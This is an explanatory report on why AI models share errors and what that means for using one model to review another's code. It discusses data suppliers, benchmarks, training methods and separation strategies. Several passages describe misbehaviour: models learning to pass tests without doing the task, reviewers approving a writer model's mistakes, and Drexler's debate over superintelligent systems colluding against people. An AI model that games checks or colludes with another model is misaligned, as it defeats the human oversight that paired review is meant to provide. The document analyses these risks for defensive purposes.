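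The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, determining whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A modest overlap in failures on one set of tests may therefore hide a common cause that would produce many more joint failures on another set.

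These percentages do not carry over directly to the best current systems. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models and the problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. They found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which gives some reason to expect better results from newer models. But two models have more chances to misread the same instruction in a real software project than in a contest problem, which has a precise specification and one correct behaviour.

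### Pairs of human and AI programs

If models share habits from their training data, it might be better to pair a model's program with a human's than with another model's. Almeida and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with "one-out-of-two" pairs, which fail only when both programs fail. They took thousands of old human-written programs from Online Judge for three small mathematical exercises and had 14 models write programs for the same exercises in four languages.

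Their main measure is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the joint failure rate of pairs. If programs failed independently, this ratio would equal one divided by the single failure rate. They recalculated it as they progressively discarded the least reliable programs. One exercise asked for a program that checks whether one number divides the factorial of another. When the single failure rate was one in 100,000, independence would have given a ratio of 100,000, but the ratio was 212 for two human-written programs, 119 for two AI-written programs and 407 for a mixed pair. In another exercise, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would.

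The advantage of mixed pairs is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. The factorial exercise had 5,000 tests, so any program that failed even one had a failure rate of at least one in 5,000. An average failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore means that at least 19 out of 20 remaining programs passed every test, and the result depends on the few that did not. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single leftover fault can inflate the ratio when the average failure rate is this low.

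Their third exercise, which had only 99 tests, illustrates the problem. The reported ratios are 2,093 for human pairs and 1,206 for AI pairs. The human pool contained 2,091 perfect programs and the AI pool 1,205. Each ratio equals the size of its pool when two faulty human programs and one faulty AI program are included. We would get this result if a pair could contain the same program twice and failed only when a faulty program was paired with itself. In that case, the ratio measures the size of the pool, not diversity. A mixed pair can never contain the same program twice, so the method favours mixed pairs.

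Almeida and colleagues also report a higher ratio for AI programs in C++ paired with AI programs in Java (44,378) than for pairs from the combined AI pool (4,790). Nogueira and colleagues, and van der Meulen and Revilla, found only small benefits from changing the language, and their results are safer to rely on.

Failure rates on individual tests give better evidence that people and models have difficulty with different inputs. In the factorial exercise, the inputs on which many human programs failed often differed from those on which many AI programs failed. In another exercise, about 43% of human programs failed on a group of 3,725 tests, compared with about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. That difference mostly reflects the greater accuracy of the commercial models, and programs from smaller open-weight models tended to fail the same tests as human programs. The human programs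 also predate AI assistance, and a programmer who now writes code with a model's help may be less independent of that model.

### From programs to judgments

All of these experiments measure errors in programs that people or models wrote, but a reviewer model has to judge someone else's program. A model that would have made the circle error might recognise it in another model's code, or might accept the code because it matches its own solution. Nobody can tell from these experiments which is more likely, so anyone assessing a reviewer has to measure how often it approves faulty work.

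A million tests of one program also cover only one piece of work by the model that wrote it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, each combination of tool, model and language produced one program. A program with the circle error failed on 419 inputs, but its model had made that mistake in only one program. The researchers acknowledge that generating the programs again would probably change the exact counts. More random inputs would give a more precise failure rate for those 48 programs, but estimating how often two models will fail together on the next task requires results from many different tasks.

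## Listing what frontier models have in common

The circle error that Ron and colleagues found appeared in programs from several companies' models, but their test could not show whether the models had learned it from the same source. To look for possible sources, an assessor can list the common causes for a particular pair of models. For each stage of training, in order, the assessor records what both developers used and an error it could cause in both models. An entry such as "both models learned from tutorials that store prices as floating-point numbers, which causes rounding errors" gives a tester a specific error to check for, while "both models learned from web text" is too vague to help.

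The assessor also has to note how strong the evidence is for each entry on the list. Public reports often show that two developers use the same supplier or method, and there is some evidence that suppliers and methods affect how a model behaves. There is much less evidence that sharing them makes two models fail on the same inputs, so most entries are inferences.

### Web text and starting weights

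Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. According to 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the Chinese market for training data, developers have used up nearly all the good human writing on the public internet. If that is right, large models from rival companies have learned from many of the same pages.

One common source of training text is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. It supplied the largest share of the text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and for Meta's first Llama models in 2023. Both companies used Wikipedia to help filter out low-quality pages. OpenAI favoured pages that resembled a reference collection including Wikipedia, while Meta favoured pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites. Both models' training text may therefore have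 included little on subjects that Wikipedia's editors neglect. Developers now publish much less about their data, so an assessor comparing two current models would often have to record a source as "probably shared".

A false claim that many websites repeat could end up in both models, and so could outdated programming advice. These inferences are plausible, but tracing a particular shared error to particular pages would be expensive, because someone would have to train large models with and without those pages.

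Shared starting weights are a more direct common cause. If two companies build products on the same open-weight model, both products inherit any faults that later training doesn't remove. The largest developers generally train their own base models, so this matters most when one of the two models comes from a smaller company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more correlated errors among models with the same provider or architecture, which gives some indirect support for the link between shared weights and shared errors. A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs may also copy its errors without using its weights.

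### Who supplies the human annotation

After pretraining, developers pay people to write example answers, compare a model's answers and specify what a good answer should contain. Much of this work goes to outside firms. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid Scale AI and similar companies billions of dollars for it.

Scale labelled data for all the major AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported that Scale's other key customers included Microsoft and xAI. In June 2025, Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

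OpenAI's finance chief initially said the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, OpenAI confirmed it was ending the relationship, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI added that Scale had met only a small part of its data needs and that the withdrawal had begun before Meta's investment. Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year and was also preparing to leave, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Both companies worried that working with Scale could reveal their research priorities to Meta, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*.

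The deal therefore drove some of Meta's competitors away from a shared supplier, but they did not all go to different ones. Surge AI, which already had higher revenue than Scale, gained from Scale's losses. *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) named both Google and OpenAI as Surge's clients. *Surge AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, adds Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Changing supplier also doesn't remove the data a developer has already bought. If OpenAI and Google still train on examples from Scale, Scale belongs on the list for their models.

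By 2026, Mercor was another supplier to several competing developers. It began as a recruitment company and now hires professionals to produce training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models.

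Meta stopped working with the data supplier Mercor after hackers breached Mercor's systems, WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Meta had not resumed the work by July. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have exposed several developers' training methods. An intruder who altered a shared supplier's data, instead of stealing it, could plant the same fault in several models.

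Picking one American and one Chinese model does not guarantee separate suppliers either. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive confirmed in December 2026 that the company has Chinese clients but said they account for under 1% of its revenue. Mercor could still supply a large part of one client's data.

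观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), which relays a New York Post article, names two more suppliers, Turing and AfterQuery. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as customers of four suppliers but does not specify which company buys from which supplier.

| Supplier | Developers that reports name as customers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI | Meta has owned 49% since 2025; OpenAI and reportedly Google moved away after the deal |
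| Surge AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta | Reportedly also supplies Chinese developers |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Meta's work still on hold in July; confirms having Chinese clients |
| Turing and AfterQuery | Some of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Reportedly also work for Chinese companies |

Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources or leaked documents, though they largely agree about who the main customers are. They don't show that any two developers bought the same data. The company named on a contract doesn't always do the work, so two developers could share a subcontractor that neither has heard of. In China, 虎嗅 describes orders worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest.

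### How a shared supplier could teach the same mistake

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes the first jobs that a writer called Katya did for Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers, and sent the work to reviewers.

A developer can use grading criteria to score a model's answers and train the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. A mistake in the criteria can therefore do more damage than a mistake in one example answer, because it affects every answer that the criteria score. If the criteria for a medical question award points for a dose that doctors have since reduced, training would push a model away from the correct dose. Two developers who bought the same question and criteria would push their models toward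 the same error.

If two developers share a supplier, the supplier's training material or quality checks could bring the same rule into both projects, even if the developers give different instructions. For example, a rule that reviewers should reject any answer without a definite conclusion could teach both models to sound certain when the evidence is unclear.

Workers can also carry habits from one project to another. Mercor cancelled Katya's project within days after she started and soon offered her a different one, rating conversations between users and a chatbot. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", so workers may not know whether they have helped train two models that will later check each other.

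Two projects are likely to share more people when they recruit from a smaller pool. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. If two projects each took 300 of them at random, about three people would work on both. If each project instead took 300 at random from the same 600 tax lawyers, about 150 would. Like Salako and Strigini's isolated programmers, even groups with no members in common could share a blind spot if they all relied on the same outdated manual.

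The AI models a supplier uses may matter as much as its workers. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If one of those models drafts or grades work for several customers, its errors could enter all of their training data. An assessor should ask the supplier which models it uses and for which customers.

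All these links from supplier to shared error are inferences from how the work is organised. Developers may already have some of the data needed to test them. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese buyers run ablation experiments, which check what each supplier's data adds to a model's performance, to see whether the data is worth the price. Two customers of the same supplier could use the same kind of experiment to test whether its data increases the overlap between their models' errors.

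### Training environments and published recipes

Suppliers now also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and feedback on its performance. For a coding task, the feedback might come from automatic tests. According to reports that EconoTimes summarises, suppliers may adapt or reuse an environment for another customer, and some offer standard datasets to several buyers.

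These products can change a model considerably. Mercor trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 specialist-written tasks, and the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells these tasks, and its result shows an effect on one model's ability, not on errors that two models share. Surge's reported sale of environments to two Chinese rivals, Moonshot and Z.ai, is more relevant to a list of common causes. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that access to these environments played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If so, the two models have a common cause that people would not expect from models with different developers.

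A model can learn errors from a training environment whose tests don't catch them. If the tests never submit the same payment twice, a program that would charge the customer for both submissions will still earn full marks. One model trained in that environment may learn to write such programs, and another may learn to treat them as finished. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, reviewers accepted many patches that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones, though the experiment doesn't show where the reviewers acquired this tendency.

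Developers with no suppliers in common may still use the same published training method. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Raters can't always detect errors, so preference training may reward answers that merely sound right. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on such ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be really useful. If one model has learned to write persuasive explanations and another to rate them highly, the second may approve the first one's mistakes, even though their developers employed different raters.

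Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human ratings with an automatic check, such as running a program or comparing a number with the known answer. This avoids the raters' mistakes but introduces any flaws in the check. Two models can both learn to pass a test without doing what the user asked, even if their developers wrote the tests separately, because people who write tests tend to leave out similar cases. This risk is hard to measure among frontier models because most of their developers use some version of both human ratings and automatic checks.

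Staff also carry methods between companies. Alexandr Wang moved to Meta from a firm that had labelled data for Google and OpenAI. Li Kuan worked on training and training materials for Alibaba's Qwen models before founding UniPat, a data supplier, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A person who has never tested a system with leap years, for example, may leave them out again at the next company. Staff moves have the weakest evidence of any item on the list, so an assessor should include a move only if they can name a specific practice that the person is likely to have brought along.

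### Benchmarks

A benchmark can influence a model that never trains on its questions, because developers try many changes to their training and tend to keep those that raise the scores they care about. Suppose a change raises a coding score by two points but doubles the number of mistakes in handling dates, which the benchmark doesn't test. Two developers who rely on that benchmark would see an improvement and might both keep the change. After many rounds, the remaining errors would be concentrated on untested inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, that concentration makes joint failures far more common than if the models failed independently.

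Public benchmarks leave a lot of work untested. Mercor, which compiles benchmarks and sells training data, found in *A benchmark map of the US economy* that 29 public benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks (5%) and 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor counted only public benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent and that models have not yet largely solved. Developers' private tests may fill some of the gaps.

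虎嗅 reports from conversations in the Chinese industry that some suppliers sell developers material to raise their benchmark scores. This includes practice packs drawn from the same source as a benchmark's questions, and reworded versions of the questions themselves. Two developers who bought the same pack would train on the same near-copies, including any wrong answers.

Benchmark errors are common enough to matter. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. According to 虎嗅, a check of 138 of its 500 problems found substantial faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems. At least 16% of the full benchmark is therefore faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contained an error.

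Faulty answer keys can make two independent models look strongly correlated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 50 of them. Two models answer those 50 correctly, so both are marked wrong. On the other 950 questions, each model errs 5% of the time, independently of the other. The benchmark would record an error rate of 9.75% for each model and a joint failure rate of 5.2%, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.49, even though the true correlation is close to zero.

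The same faulty key can also hide a shared error. If both developers train on near-copies of the 50 questions, both models may learn the wrong answers. The benchmark would then mark those answers correct, and the models' scores would rise because they had learned errors. When two models agree with a disputed key, an assessor therefore has to check whether the answer is correct.

### Similar answers from different companies' models

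If frontier models share so many influences, their answers should resemble one another even when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning effectively identical.

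The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a line of phone cases. The researchers also found the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight; it would have been one if each model's answers were completely distinct from the others'.

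Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study therefore scored about the same as pairs of answers with different ideas.

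Some of the effect remains after this criticism. In the original data, pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But that comparison uses repeated answers from a single model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different companies' models agree. Schaeffer and colleagues found clearer evidence of agreement in their own test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river.

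People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be repeating a human preference. Neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on AI-generated text as possible causes but tested neither. Their results also provide little evidence about joint failures, because models that use the same river metaphor haven't made an error. Song's figure from the first section is more relevant to a reviewer, although it doesn't identify a cause either. In that study, two models chose the same wrong answer in about 60% of their joint failures.

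### A list for two invented models

Suppose that model A writes bug fixes for payment software and model B, from another company, reviews them. Both developers have answered an assessor's questions about how they trained their models. The list might look like this:

| Stage | What A and B have in common | Error this could plant in both | Link to shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The same public crawl and open-source code | Storing money as floating-point numbers, which causes rounding errors | Inferred |
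| Starting weights | Nothing, according to both developers | None by this route | Not applicable if the statements are true |
| Human annotation | One supplier; its subcontractors are unknown | Treating a fix as correct because it follows the supplier's preferred style | Inferred |
| Reward and preference data | Different raters, similar instructions to prefer clear explanations | A writes a confident explanation of a bad fix, and B accepts it | Inferred |
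| Training environments | The same purchased coding environment, whose tests never repeat a payment | Missing a bug that charges a customer twice | Inferred; a supplier has demonstrated that bought tasks change a model's performance |
| Published methods | Reinforcement learning on programs that must pass tests | Satisfying the tests instead of the bug report | Inferred |
| Evaluation | The same coding benchmark, with some faulty tests | Preferring behaviour that the faulty tests reward | Inferred for the models' behaviour; demonstrated by calculation for the measured correlation |
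| Staff | B's head of training data used to do the same job at A's developer | Omitting currencies without decimal places, such as the yen | Inferred |

A single shared cause can matter more than all the others if it affects common inputs, so the number of shared items does not indicate how often the models will fail together. For example, if 1% of bug fixes involve repeated payments, A gets half of those wrong, and B approves half of A's faulty ones, then both models fail on 0.25% of all bug fixes from this cause alone. That is an eighth of the 2% ceiling in the first section's invented certificate. If 10% of fixes involve repeated payments, the rate rises to 2.5%, which exceeds the ceiling even without any other cause.

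The assessor can turn most rows into test cases, such as a payment that arrives twice or a refund in yen. If both models handle a case correctly, the assessor can worry less about that error, though the same cause could have caused others. If both fail, the case may just be hard, so the result doesn't prove that the suspected cause is responsible. The developers could test this further by running the same cases on versions of their models from before and after they bought the environment.

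The subcontractors should stay on the list as "unknown" rather than "not shared", because nobody has checked. The row on starting weights also depends entirely on what the developers told the assessor, who would need records or tests of the models to confirm it.

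## Choosing what to keep separate: data, teams, architectures and objectives

A developer who has listed the common causes behind two models can try to remove some of them by changing one model's training data, team, architecture (the design of the neural network) or objective (what training rewards). Some of these changes cost almost nothing, and others cost as much as a second frontier model.

In 2022, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that many different AI systems could safely check one another even if nobody could trust any of them alone. He was responding to the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would collude against people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats his argument. Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, provided that a single defector can expose the rest. It also becomes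 harder if the systems have different training histories and opposing objectives, can communicate only through a few controlled channels, and know little about one another's circumstances. He adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals and critics improve the answers.

Critics reply that very intelligent systems could all gain by cooperating, and might predict each other's behaviour well enough to do so without exchanging messages. Drexler answers that this shows at most that some arrangements would fail, which is compatible with his claim that some would work. His argument is less reassuring for a setup with only one writer and one reviewer, because there is no third system to expose collusion between them and the reviewer has to read everything the writer produces. Opposing objectives also don't prevent honest mistakes, since two systems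 that would readily expose each other can still both accept a false claim they learned from the same source.

### Models from rival companies

Models from rival companies already differ in their teams, and partly in their data and design, so their errors give some idea of what these separations achieve together. In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used regression to estimate how this rate changes with the features of the pair.

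| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 points | Not recorded |
| Effect of a gap in size one standard deviation wider | −2.2 points | Not recorded |
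| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Accuracy matters at least as much as who made the models. The Hugging Face equation predicts that two models of average accuracy with the same company and architecture would give the same wrong answer on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. It predicts the same rate for two models with different companies and architectures if each is two standard deviations more accurate than average. If that pattern holds, more accurate models lose much of the benefit of having different makers.

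The faulty MMLU questions described in the previous section may explain part of the pattern, because both leaderboards draw on that exam. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so the faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and better models may choose those more often.

In a third test, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a company made no clear difference. Company names can also mislead about whether models are independent. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

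The errors of recent frontier models show no sign of becoming less correlated. *FinGREAT* (2026) tests how well models classify financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each made 35 errors on 483 passages, and they shared 27 of them. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. The counts imply an error correlation of about 0.75. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the pair from rival companies was no less correlated than the pair from one company. Ambiguous passages might explain some of the overlap, although only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test.

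Some high correlations between models' errors are weaker evidence of dependence than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who each sensibly give rain a 50% chance will have the same error whether or not it rains. Unpredictable events would therefore produce a high correlation even between models with nothing in common.

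A developer choosing among existing models can look at how differently they write instead of who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures this with file compression, because two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. The researchers compared answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests, after removing the effects of length and of how often each character occurs. Models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other, equally capable groups. The gain is small, but the method needs no new training and no answer key.

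### Data

The simplest way to give two models different data is to shuffle one collection of web pages and train each model on half of it. The halves share no pages, but the models learn almost the same things from them. If a false claim appears on ten pages, the chance that all ten land in the same half is only 1 in 512. Random splitting therefore separates the models only on claims that appear on very few pages.

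Splitting the training data between models also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) cites earlier work in which researchers trained several image classifiers on subsets of one dataset. The combined classifiers were no more accurate than a single classifier trained on the whole dataset.

Withholding a different input from each model may not make their errors much more independent either. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict house prices in California, each without a different input, such as the age of the houses. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

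Sources that differ in kind offer more. One model could learn about medicine from textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the other from hospital records. A developer can make such a split in several ways:

- **By source.** All the pages from a website or publisher go to one model, which keeps an editor's recurring mistakes on one side. Sites that copy from each other need to stay together.
- **By date.** A model that learns only from text written before 2022 can't absorb errors from the chatbot output that later spread across the web. It also misses everything discovered since, and both models may still learn older errors.
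- **By language.** Training one model mostly on English and the other mostly on Chinese separates errors that circulate in one language. Translations carry some errors across, and most languages have too little text for a frontier model.

Before relying on any of these splits, the developer has to look for near-duplicates, such as two copies of an article with different dates and menus. One common method breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. It then divides the number of runs that two pages share by the number that appear in either. Doing this for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash first gives each page a short signature. The chance that two signatures match at any one position equals the similarity of the pages. The program cuts each signature into groups of positions and fully compares two pages only if an entire group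 matches. With 20 groups of five positions, the chance of finding a pair with similarity s is:

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

This is over 99.9% for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and under 5% for pages at 0.3, so the program rarely spends time on unrelated pages.

The search finds copied wording but not copied beliefs. Many people believe that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass is a liquid that flows very slowly. A travel guide and a chemistry forum could both repeat this claim without sharing any run of five words. Two models could therefore both learn that glass flows, even if their training collections pass every test for duplicates.

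A false claim is especially hard for a model to reject when it is repeated in a consistent form. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports tests of small models trained on a mixture of correct and false answers. When all the false answers followed one rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in only 47% of comparisons, which is about chance. When the false answers followed two different rules, the figure rose to 79%. It rose because the two kinds of false answer split their probability between them, while the correct answers' share of the total stayed at about 48%. Splitting the data between two models by source could help if each source had its own version of an error, since the models would then disagree and someone could investigate.

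The evidence on whether different training data makes language models more independent is discouraging. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating small models' pretraining on the same data changed which prompts got past their safety training much more than changing the data did. Those results concern refusals, not factual errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from four developers answered the same questions about 300 writing systems. They overstated and understated the same features to nearly the same degree, with an average correlation of 0.94. The study attributes this to training material that all current models share. The correlation measures the models' overall tendencies, not how often two of them get the same question wrong.

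### Teams

Separate teams can remove common causes of error that no list of data sources would reveal, such as the way staff word their instructions to raters or the cases they forget to test. The developer gives each team its own staff, raters and tools, and forbids the teams to discuss the work with each other. Within one company, this means paying twice for much of the same expertise, and buying the second model from a competitor is far cheaper.

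Shared requirements can undo much of this separation. Suppose both teams receive a document that allows refunds within 30 days but doesn't say whether the day of purchase counts. If both teams count it when they shouldn't, both models will reject the same valid refunds. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, an unclear passage in the specification caused some of the joint failures between different companies' models. A developer could ask two people to separately interview the client and write the requirements. Someone would then have to reconcile the two documents, but any conflict between them would show where the client's wishes were unclear.

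Staff moves and shared data suppliers can also undo the separation, as the previous section described. A developer can forbid moves during a project and keep a record of who worked on each model, but it can't remove what people learned in their previous jobs.

The company effect that Kim and colleagues measured, only 2 to 7 percentage points, is the nearest thing to a test of team separation. It probably overstates what separate teams achieve, because models from one company usually also share data and starting weights, which may account for part of the effect.

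### Architectures

Almost all frontier language models are transformers, a type of neural network that compares every part of a text with the parts before it. A second model with a different architecture could avoid errors that come from the transformer design, such as losing track of details in a very long document. But the developer has to train that model from scratch, with software and hardware mostly tuned for transformers, and it may be less accurate.

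The idea gained support from experiments on image classifiers. In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 of them. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it to an increasing extent. The smallest difference was a new set of random starting weights, followed by different training settings, a different architecture, a different objective and finally different data. For most comparisons, they used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy. They measured d, the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. If the models' error rates are e1 and e2, then:

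joint failure rate = (e1 + e2 − d) / 2

A larger d therefore means fewer joint failures when accuracy stays the same, and d rose with each larger difference in training. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the test images correctly, and ALIGN, a model trained to match web images to their captions, classified 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. The gain came partly from specialisation. CLIP, another model trained on captions, was better than ResNet-50 at recognising man-made objects but worse at recognising nature.

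This ordering suggests that changing the architecture reduces error similarity less than changing the data or objective. But the models whose errors were least similar to ResNet-50's tended to differ from it in both data and objective, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered more. Only two models differed from ResNet-50 in objective alone.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) isolated the effect of architecture on language models. They trained a transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the probabilities that the models gave to words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between models with different architectures.

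Any language model soon learns that some words are common and others rare, and this alone produces a high correlation, so two models could agree closely on ordinary words and still make different mistakes on a medical question. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards. All three architectures used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, so the experiment couldn't detect any benefit from changing it, which might affect errors in spelling or arithmetic.

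Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between images and text. On photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Errors were more widely correlated among language models. The researchers attribute this to the models' shared transformer design, but the models had probably also learned from much of the same web text. The architecture effect that Kim and colleagues reported has a similar weakness, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted from the same few base models and so share starting weights.

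A reviewer that makes different mistakes from the model it checks is useful only if someone knows when to believe it. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that label political documents. The models that generate text, called decoders, shared an average of 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The study also tests an encoder, an older kind of model that reads a whole document and assigns a label. It notes that combining the two kinds would still require a rule for when the encoder should overrule the decoders. That rule is hard to write without correct answers to consult.

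### Objectives

Changing the objective is often cheaper, because a developer can start from an existing model and alter only the later stages of training. The developer could reward one copy, the writer, for producing programs that pass tests, and another, the reviewer, for finding planted faults. This might stop the reviewer from learning the writer's habit of satisfying the tests while ignoring the request. Both copies would keep any errors from pretraining, and a reviewer rewarded only for finding faults may start to report faults that don't exist.

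Some developers change only the random seed. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Groups whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than groups whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than a single reward model. But in both kinds of group, every reward model sometimes favoured the same superficial feature, such as answers in the form of lists, and the language model learned to exploit it.

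Other researchers train models to differ from one another. Liu and Yao introduced negative correlation learning in 1999 for groups of models that predict a number and then average their predictions. Let fᵢ be one model's prediction, f̄ the group's average and y the correct value. In simplified form, training makes each model minimise:

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term penalises error, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards distance from the average. Suppose the correct value is 10. If two models both predict 12, their average is also wrong by 2. If one predicts 8 and the other 12, each is still wrong by 2, but their average is correct. A program that compared their answers would also detect the disagreement.

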